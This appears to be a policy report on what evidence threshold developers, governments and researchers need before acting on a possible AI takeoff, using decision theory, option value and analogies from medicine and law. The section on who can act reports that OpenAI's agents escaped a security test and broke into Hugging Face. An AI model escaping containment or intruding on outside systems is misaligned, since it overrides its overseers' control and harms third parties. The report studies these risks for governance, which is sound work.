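# How Much Evidence Should Developers, Governments and Researchers Require Before Acting on a Possible AI Takeoff?

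## What an AI takeoff is and who might have to respond

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and many writers call it an intelligence explosion. It was mostly a subject for speculation for decades, but it became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) used the models for a growing share of their own programming and research.

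*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a period in which years of advances arrive within months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so people who would be close to such an event take the possibility seriously.

The speed of a takeoff matters mainly because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this by replaying the century from 1925 at ten times the pace. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper is about technology in general, but anyone deciding what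 to do about the AI systems themselves would also have less time. If they wait for proof, they may fail to act in time on a real takeoff (a missed alarm), but if they act on the first hint, they may hold up useful work over a takeoff that isn't happening (a false alarm).

### How the loop works

Most AI research is a cycle of small steps. Somebody proposes a change to a model or to the way it learns, writes the code, tries it on a small scale, reads the results and, if the change helps, builds it into a large training run. AI entered this cycle at the coding step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how that happened at one company. Until 2025, employees copied short snippets from a chatbot. They then began using agents that could edit whole files, and later agents that run the code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

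Running experiments is a short step from there. At every model release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on this task. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not imply that real training runs would speed up by the same factor.

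Models have also begun to propose ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models.

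Recursive self-improvement occurs when an improved AI model is used to develop its own successor. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. This loop is faster for software than for chips, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

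The AI workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that figure is ten times too high, there would be 2 million, compared with the thousands frontier developers employ now. The estimate rests on the strong assumption that models will reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

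### Why it might compound, and what might damp it

More researchers do not guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chip-making, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. In the model Chan and colleagues use, the quality of AI software, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps (duplicated effort lowers it), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether progress accelerates then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Growth speeds up as the software improves if r is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

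Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose analysis Chan and colleagues rely on, estimated r from the history of three AI subfields and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If we use the averages of their figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress that would take a year at the present pace takes five weeks.

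The 17-month figure is too uncertain to rely on. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1, where progress fades. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers, and the true r may be lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and including them could raise r. The calculation also starts from full automation with no other bottleneck, which no company has achieved.

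Computing power is one such bottleneck. A million automated researchers would still need hardware to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little data available is evidence against an explosion from software alone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that small experiments may be a poor guide at the frontier. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. This is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, also limit how short each cycle can be unless developers find ways around them.

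Tasks that resist automation also limit the speedup. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and people take as long as ever over the last tenth, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As models produced more code, human review of the code became the new bottleneck. People disagree about how much such bottlenecks will slow progress. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed to double the overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a fivefold speedup of research labour would be enough.

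Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that productivity gains had not reached the level needed to set off a takeoff, but that the gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

### How far automation has gone

In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of that paper by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic reported the underlying numbers itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

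That is a startling rise, even though it comes from one company's count of its own work, but its effect on the speed of research is less clear. If the other 74% includes tasks that everyone else has to wait for, the pace of research may change much less than the share of automated work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was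 a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Choosing the next step in research is still largely human work. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models have become fairly good at avoiding researchers' wrong turns but remain poor at matching their good choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model that could see how the session ended judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models won only about 20% of the time.

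### How AI researchers divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

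Interviewees who agreed that the loop is possible disagreed about how it would go. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance.

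The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. People inside the companies have repeatedly seen AI overcome predicted barriers. But believers are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that people who talk about an intelligence explosion there can be dismissed as crackpots. The insiders may therefore have better evidence, stronger motives to believe, or both, and interviews can't establish which.

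The numbers also don't measure opinion across the field. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before the automation figures of 2026, which may have changed some sceptics' views.

Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. This bears on who could respond to a takeoff, as does the group's disagreement over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments once a system crossed them. One former company researcher thought the difficulty was timing, because a limit that comes too early hampers useful work and one that comes too late is worthless. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

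### Who can act, and the case for different thresholds

A frontier developer can delay training its next model or restrict internal use of a model. OpenAI did both on a small scale in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In August it also confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that computing on Astra-class models then fell by a further 59% in a week, but that growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model therefore did little to slow research overall. A company can also stop development altogether. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for coordinating the pace of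 frontier development, expects that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who leads.

A government can order a halt that binds every company in its jurisdiction. It might suspend a model, stop a training run or pause particular research workloads in data centres. Chan and colleagues propose preparing for the last of these, and also discuss conditions for continued development and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

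An individual researcher can do none of this, but can change projects (for instance, from making models more capable to making them safer), decline a piece of work, resign, or warn colleagues, officials or the public.

This report tests the argument that developers, governments and researchers should act on different amounts of evidence. An actor's evidence threshold for an action is the lowest probability of a takeoff at which it should take that action. The argument has three premises. First, the actors see different information. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Second, some actions are easier to reverse than others. A company can restart a training run that it has delayed, but a researcher cannot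 take back a public warning. Third, the harm from a mistake differs in size and falls on different people, depending on whether a company loses its lead, a government shuts down a safe model, a researcher loses a career, or any of them fails to act during a real takeoff. If the premises hold, a single trigger for everyone, such as one benchmark score at which the company pauses, the government issues its order and the researcher speaks out, would come too early for some of them and too late for others.

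## How the costs of error set an evidence threshold

How sure an actor should be before acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Doctors, for example, may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when they think malaria isn't very likely, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious spot on the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). *Rational decision making in medicine* explains that doctors need a cut-off because they have to make a yes-or-no decision about treatment from evidence that comes in degrees.

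### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an actor must decide now whether to do something, such as delay a training run, and believes with probability p that a takeoff is under way. Let B be the net loss that the action avoids if the takeoff is real: how much better things go with the action than without it, after we subtract what the action itself costs. Let C be the cost of acting if there is no takeoff. The expected gain from acting is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)C, so the actor should act when

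pB > (1 − p)C.

The two sides are equal at the evidence threshold, p* = C/(B + C). If a missed takeoff and a false alarm are equally bad, p* is 50%. If a missed takeoff is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* falls to 10%, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it rises to 90%.

The probability p does not appear in the formula for p*, so actors whose information leads them to different estimates of p can still have the same threshold. An Anthropic employee who has read the evidence that the company redacted from METR's assessment may have a much higher p than a minister who hasn't, and may cross that threshold months earlier. The evidence would change the employee's threshold only if it also changed their view of how much harm a takeoff would do or how well the action would work.

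The amount of evidence needed to reach a threshold also depends on how likely a takeoff seemed beforehand. Two officials who agree about every cost, and so set the same threshold of 30%, can still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose that before they look at the latest data, one thinks the chance of a takeoff is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%. By Bayes' rule, the first needs data that would be about eight times as likely to turn up in a takeoff as without one, while the second needs data that would be only about 1.7 times as likely.

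It is easy to count the same uncertainty in both p and B. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors do this when they define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. The equivalent mistake here would be to define a takeoff as a catastrophe. The chance that a takeoff ends well belongs in B, so also lowering p because a takeoff might be harmless would count that chance twice.

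The formula treats the choice as now or never, so it leaves out the value of keeping options open while better evidence comes in.

### Three actions with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Action | Cost if there is no takeoff (C) | Net loss avoided if there is one (B) | Threshold (p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short delay by one company | 1 | 9 | 10% |
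| National shutdown of AI development | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Public accusation that a company is hiding a takeoff | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Short delay by one company while rivals continue regardless | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Suppose p is 20%. The short delay has an expected gain of 1.8 and an expected loss of 0.8, so the company should delay. A national shutdown has an expected gain of 14 and an expected loss of 24, so the government should hold off, even though a shutdown would do far more good than the delay if the takeoff were real. The accusation's expected loss is no greater than the delay's, but it also achieves little (perhaps the facts would have come out anyway), so at 20% it would be a mistake.

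The figures in the first row depend on the delay slowing the takeoff. If rival companies continue regardless, B might fall from 9 to 1, which would raise the threshold from 10% to 50% even though the delay causes the same loss as before. An action that causes little loss therefore needs little evidence only if it also works. If the delay achieves nothing, B is −1 because the company still bears the loss, and even certainty about the takeoff would not justify the delay.

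Medicine has the same rule. In one version of the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive, the threshold probability of disease is the harm of the treatment divided by the harm of the disease that it prevents. An equally harmful drug that prevents half as much of the disease's harm therefore needs twice the probability of disease before a doctor should prescribe it.

A real delay shows how hard these numbers are to estimate. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. If better security is worth having even without a takeoff, we should subtract its value from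 C. If that value exceeds the cost of the delay, C is negative and the company needs no evidence of a takeoff to justify the delay.

B is harder. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly behind. These results come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and the value of the extra months depends on what people do with them.

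In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. If so, B is small for a delay by one company and large for a slowdown that includes China. But Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. A delay that barely slows the takeoff could therefore have a large B if it persuades rivals to join.

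The evidence threshold therefore depends more on the action than on who takes it. A government would need much less evidence to request data from developers than to shut them down. Even for the same delay, the company in the table should have two different thresholds, depending on what its rivals do.

Schauer and Zeckhauser, two Harvard professors, describe a Vermont police officer who got his job back after a court acquitted him of sexually harassing a police employee. The jury heard the complainant, but the court barred similar testimony from four other witnesses. Even all five accounts together might have been too weak to convict the officer but strong enough to keep him out of the job, because a conviction and a dismissal have different consequences.

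### The same idea in science and law

Philosophers of science reached this idea by asking whether scientists can keep values out of their work. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision must "depend on how serious a mistake would be." We should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

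The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis "inductive risk". Some philosophers objected that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. This division of labour would be attractive for a takeoff, with an evaluator such as METR estimating p and a government choosing p*. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. I don't think this settles the matter, since an evaluator can report a wide range and let officials decide how to handle it.

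A better answer, from Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that judgements about the costs of error come in before there is any probability to report. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Experts examined the rats' liver slides for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides and resorted to majority votes.

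Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may harm the public, while calling every one a cancer may burden industry with needless rules. The higher doses left visible damage on the slides, so having the pathologists work blind would not have removed the problem. Regulators who saw only the totals could not tell which mistake the pathologists had preferred to risk.

Measurements of AI research probably involve similar choices. When Anthropic counts the work its models complete with only high-level supervision, somebody has to decide how much human help is too much. People may classify borderline tasks differently depending on whether they worry more about false alarms or missed alarms. An official who receives only the final percentage may therefore be getting somebody else's view of B and C along with the evidence.

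In 1968 John Kaplan applied decision theory to trials. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, the result is that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Replacing Dg with B and Di with C gives the threshold for acting on a possible takeoff. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, which is the usual assumption in civil cases, it is 50%.

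Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, thinks the 50% rule appeals largely because no other number is obvious. Kaplow also shows that Kaplan's kind of calculation suits decisions about future conduct better than decisions about punishing past conduct. When a court punishes past conduct, its standard of proof mainly affects how people behave beforehand. A low standard deters harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones. When an authority decides whether to allow future conduct, such as a merger or a nuclear power plant, the problem is much closer to a doctor's, and the right probability could be almost anything, depending on the possible harm and benefits. For example, a driving examiner should be surer that a driver is safe if that driver will carry hazardous substances.

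Decisions about a takeoff mostly concern future conduct, so the simple formula suits them fairly well. But a standing rule can change behaviour in advance. If companies know that a certain measurement will trigger a shutdown, they may stop taking it, which counts against the rule even if no shutdown ever happens. Kaplow adds that a very high standard may be justified where officials could use the law against their opponents. For a national shutdown, C should include the risk of such abuse.

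### Can anyone estimate the numbers?

The law professor Laurence Tribe was sceptical of this approach. In *Trial by Mathematics*, he concluded that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in court trials, and that the methods conflict with other important values. The first objection applies even more strongly to a takeoff, because there is no equivalent of the clinical trials that doctors use to estimate a drug's benefits and harms.

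Rough numbers can be enough. If a company thinks that missing a takeoff would be between 3 and 19 times as bad as a needless delay, its threshold lies between 5% and 25%. It should delay if p is clearly above 25% and carry on if p is clearly below 5%. We can also start with a threshold and work out the ratio of harms it implies. Clinicians can often say how sure they want to be before they treat a disease, even if they have never put a number on the harms. Similarly, an official who would order a shutdown at 30% but no lower is treating a missed takeoff as about 2.3 times as bad as a needless shutdown.

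An actor that declines to pick a number and waits for proof still has a threshold. If proof means 95% certainty, the actor is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed takeoff. That could be right for some actions, but it needs an argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history doesn't show that people who want more evidence of a takeoff are insincere. Casper and colleagues themselves think that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce more evidence.

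The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". If AI progress is extremely rapid, governments that wait until the risk of losing control of AI is clear may not have time to prepare, but if they prepare early they may spend resources on a risk that never materialises. The formula can't settle the choice when plausible values of B and C differ so much that the threshold could be 2% or 80%. People can still use it to find out whether they disagree about the probability of a takeoff or about how harmful each mistake would be, which call for different kinds of argument.

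### When the stakes are enormous

If a takeoff could end in human extinction, B might be so large that p* is practically zero. If the shutdown in the table had a B of 1 million instead of 70, its threshold would drop from 30% to 0.003%. The formula would then seem to justify almost any action on very weak evidence.

One reply is that the stakes may be enormous on both sides. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where people often defend a high standard of proof by saying that the stakes are high. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and if the costs of both errors grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because of AI's great benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. If a shutdown would have those effects, its C is far more than 30. Even then, someone who thinks that extinction is thousands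 of times worse than any of them will still get a tiny threshold.

A better reply is that B measures the loss the action avoids, which may be a tiny fraction of the loss from the disaster. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 1 million, and that a short delay during a takeoff lowers its probability by one in 100,000. The delay then prevents an expected loss of 10. The delay itself causes a loss of 1, so B is 9 and the threshold is back at 10%. A drastic action could even make things worse, for instance if a shutdown in one country allowed a less careful developer elsewhere to take the lead. B would then be negative, and assigning a larger loss to extinction would strengthen the case against the shutdown.

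A low threshold seems right for the remaining actions, which have little downside, are effective and address a very large harm. Kaplow compares them to taking vitamins, which can make sense even for a small chance of benefit. Some probabilities are too small to act on, such as Douglas's example of being hit by a meteorite, but the formula has no such cut-off. Judging by the evidence that Chan and colleagues review, a takeoff is not that improbable.

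Even a very low evidence threshold would not justify every action. The MIT notes raise the worry that weighing costs case by case could favor convicting a man whom everyone knows to be innocent. Most people would reject that verdict whatever the calculation showed. Rights and law similarly limit a government that wants to coerce companies or individuals because of a possible takeoff, regardless of B and C.

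### Whose costs count

So far B and C have included everyone's gains and losses, but a company has reasons to count only its own. For society, the short delay prevents a harm of 10 and costs 1, so B is 9, C is 1 and the threshold is 10%. The company might count only 6 of the 10, because the rest of the harm would fall on other people. It might also put its cost at 3, because it would lose customers to rivals. Society loses much less from that, since the customers still get a product. The company's B is then 6 − 3 = 3 and its C is 3, so its threshold is 50%. For any probability between 10% and 50%, it would refuse a delay that society should want.

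Kaplow's analysis of licensing includes private benefits. If an authority prohibits a harmless activity, the lost private benefit is a social cost. The company is wrong to leave out the harm to others and to count its competitors' gains as a loss.

The same incentives can distort p. The *International AI Safety Report* says that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which makes independent evaluators especially valuable. A company that wants to keep training may therefore set its threshold too high and also underestimate how close it is to that threshold. But a company in the lead might have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a slowdown that binds everyone could keep its rivals behind.

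Companies sometimes accept costs of this kind. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that, Ortutay reports, raised a record $81 billion. But a delay of about six weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if acting meant losing its lead. The company in the example would no longer lose customers to its rivals if they agreed to the same delay. Its cost would fall from 3 to 1, which would raise its B from 3 to 5. Its threshold would drop from 50% to about 17%, closer to society's 10% but still too high, because the company ignores the harm to other people.

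## Which actions can be undone

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting, but an actor can often take a small step, wait for better evidence and then decide again. Whether that is wise depends on how easily the actor can undo the step and how much it could still achieve later if it did nothing today.

An action is reversible if the actor can largely undo its effects without much expense or effort if it turns out to be a mistake. How much the action itself costs is a separate question. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) gives buying bonds as an example of a reversible investment and advertising as an irreversible one. A firm that puts $10 million into bonds can usually sell them the next month and recover most of the money, while a firm that spends $10,000 on an advertisement can't get it back. Similarly, an employee who posts a company's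 secret training method online spends nothing, but nobody can make the method secret again.

No action is fully reversible. As Sunstein points out, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost the afternoon for good. The useful questions are how much of an action's effect remains and how hard it would be to remove. In the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) adds that effects can also fade without anyone reversing them. For example, if campaigners persuade politicians that an issue is urgent, then change their own minds and stop campaigning, other priorities may push the issue off the agenda.

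### Why an open choice has value

Two papers from 1974 worked out the value of being able to undo a decision. In one, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging once they know more about its value, but if they clear it, they can't act on what they learn later. They should therefore reduce their estimate of the expected benefits of clearing it to account for losing that choice.

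Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. They call the value of keeping a choice open option value, or quasi-option value when they need to distinguish it from an older concept.

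Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. If a and b are the uncertain future payoffs of two choices, then

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is the expected payoff for someone who learns which choice is better before making it. The second is the expected payoff for someone who has to choose using the averages. The first term can never be smaller, and the two are equal if nothing new comes to light or if no possible news would change the decision.

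The original proofs of the irreversibility effect covered all-or-nothing choices and simple (linear) benefits, but AI research can be slowed by degrees. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the effect also holds widely for choices of degree, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

### A delay with numbers

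Suppose a government thinks the chance of a takeoff is 20%. As in the earlier invented example, a national shutdown gains 70 if the takeoff is real and loses 30 if it isn't, and the government can't recover the 30 by changing its mind. It could instead order a short delay in training, which loses 2 either way. By the end of the delay, the evidence will show whether the takeoff is real. If it is, a shutdown will still gain 70. If the government lets training continue while it waits for the same evidence, a shutdown will gain only 20 because the takeoff will have gone too far.

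| Choice today | Result if the takeoff is real | Result if it isn't | Expected value at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down now | 70 | −30 | −10 |
| Delay, then decide | 68 | −2 | 12 |
| Carry on, then decide | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Carry on whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay is the better choice. The government can expect 0.2 × 70 = 14 if it learns the truth before deciding, and 0 if it has to decide while the probability is still 20%. The option value of the delay is therefore 14, or 12 after subtracting the 2 lost by delaying.

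The threshold for a shutdown was 30% when the only alternative was never to act. With the delay available, the government should carry on below 4%, delay between 4% and about 93%, and shut down immediately only above that. The middle range is wide because this delay stops the takeoff completely and the evidence is perfect. If part of the takeoff continued during the delay, so that a later shutdown gained only 50, the threshold for an immediate shutdown would fall to 56%.

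Imperfect evidence makes the delay less valuable. Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time, whether or not the takeoff is real. An alarm would then raise the probability of a real takeoff from 20% to 50%, which is enough to justify a shutdown, and the delay would be worth 4.4. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, an alarm would raise the probability to just 27%. The government would carry on whatever the evidence showed, so the delay would waste 2. Officials who propose a delay should therefore be able to name a result that would change their next decision.

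Option value also can't make up for poor estimates of the stakes. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Not knowing whether a shutdown would gain 70 or 7 may matter more than anything in the table.

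### Doing nothing can be irreversible

In the example, carrying on gives up most of what a later shutdown could achieve, though it looks like the cautious choice because the government commits itself to nothing. Sunstein makes this point about climate change, where some people wanted to study the problem before paying to reduce emissions. That makes sense only if waiting does little harm, but greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

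There may be much less time to respond to a takeoff. If a dangerous model leaks, nobody can later recall every copy. Research methods also spread, and a company that has come to depend on AI researchers may be unable to return quickly to human ones. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can increase but never decrease. In this model, going slower now preserves the option of halting later if bad news arrives.

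However, some information about a technology comes only from building it. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which for AI would mean training or deploying a larger system to see what happens. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, an article on genetically modified organisms, Charlier shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information. The case for delaying AI training is therefore stronger if researchers can learn what they need from existing models and small experiments. If they could learn it only from the next large model, a delay would postpone that knowledge along with the danger.

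Acting can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein gives two examples from climate policy. Countries that burn less fossil fuel may build more nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks of their own, and money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered even if warming turns out to be mild. Fisher writes that it isn't clear in the abstract whether uncertainty and irreversibility favour acting on climate change sooner or later.

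The same is true of a takeoff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that AI will speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If it does, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during a long pause, and restarting research won't bring them back. An authoritarian state that gained a decisive lead might also keep it. A rule against irreversible harm is no help in choosing between these losses and the loss of control over AI, because it forbids all of them. Sunstein (2003) rejected the strongest form of the precautionary principle because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. But a short delay makes less of either kind of loss permanent than a long shutdown or business as usual would.

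### Five actions compared

| Action | What the actor can restore | What it can't restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay by a company | The training run, with the same data and staff | The lost lead over rivals and the revenue from an earlier release |
| Waiting period before internal use | Full use of the model when the period ends | The research the model would have done in the meantime |
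| Temporary government order | The company's permission to train or run the model | Customers who have left, and a world without the precedent |
| Resignation | A job, possibly at another AI company | Access to inside evidence, and perhaps influence over colleagues |
| Published warning | The record, through a correction or retraction | Disclosed secrets, and some of the author's reputation if the warning was wrong |

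The waiting period is the easiest to undo, because the company already has the model and can start using it in research at any time. A company that delays training has to make up for lost time, but growth in computing power makes this easier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power quadruples in a year. If the company starts a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier. But its rivals' computing power is probably growing too, so the extra capacity restores the company's pace of research but not necessarily its lead.

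A government can lift an order, but the precedent remains. That precedent may be useful if the order was justified, but a later government could also use it as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes.

A researcher who resigns may find another job within weeks but will no longer see the measurements that prompted the resignation, and so will be less able to tell if the evidence later becomes much stronger. Asking to move to a safety project instead keeps more choices open.

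How far a researcher can retract a warning depends on what it contains. A warning that relies on public facts and admits uncertainty is fairly easy to correct, and the attention it draws may fade. If it contains confidential results, a retraction can't make them confidential again. MichaelA also mentions public discussion that makes an issue partisan. The people who took part may be unable to undo that effect even if they withdraw every claim.

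These differences support the premise that some actions are easier to reverse than others, but they aren't a basis for ranking developers, governments and researchers by how easily they can reverse what they do. A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download can't get them back, while a researcher who raises a concern privately with a manager has given up very little.

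### When a reversible step goes wrong

Temporary measures can last for decades. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. By law the emergency ends each year unless the president renews it, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. An order restricting AI models could also keep being renewed, since an official who lifts it too early will be blamed for a disaster, while the harm from keeping it too long is spread across many people and hard to see. An expiry date helps less if renewal becomes routine. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, cautions that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if there is a meaningful decision to make later. For an emergency order, that means whoever renews it must be required to justify the renewal with new evidence.

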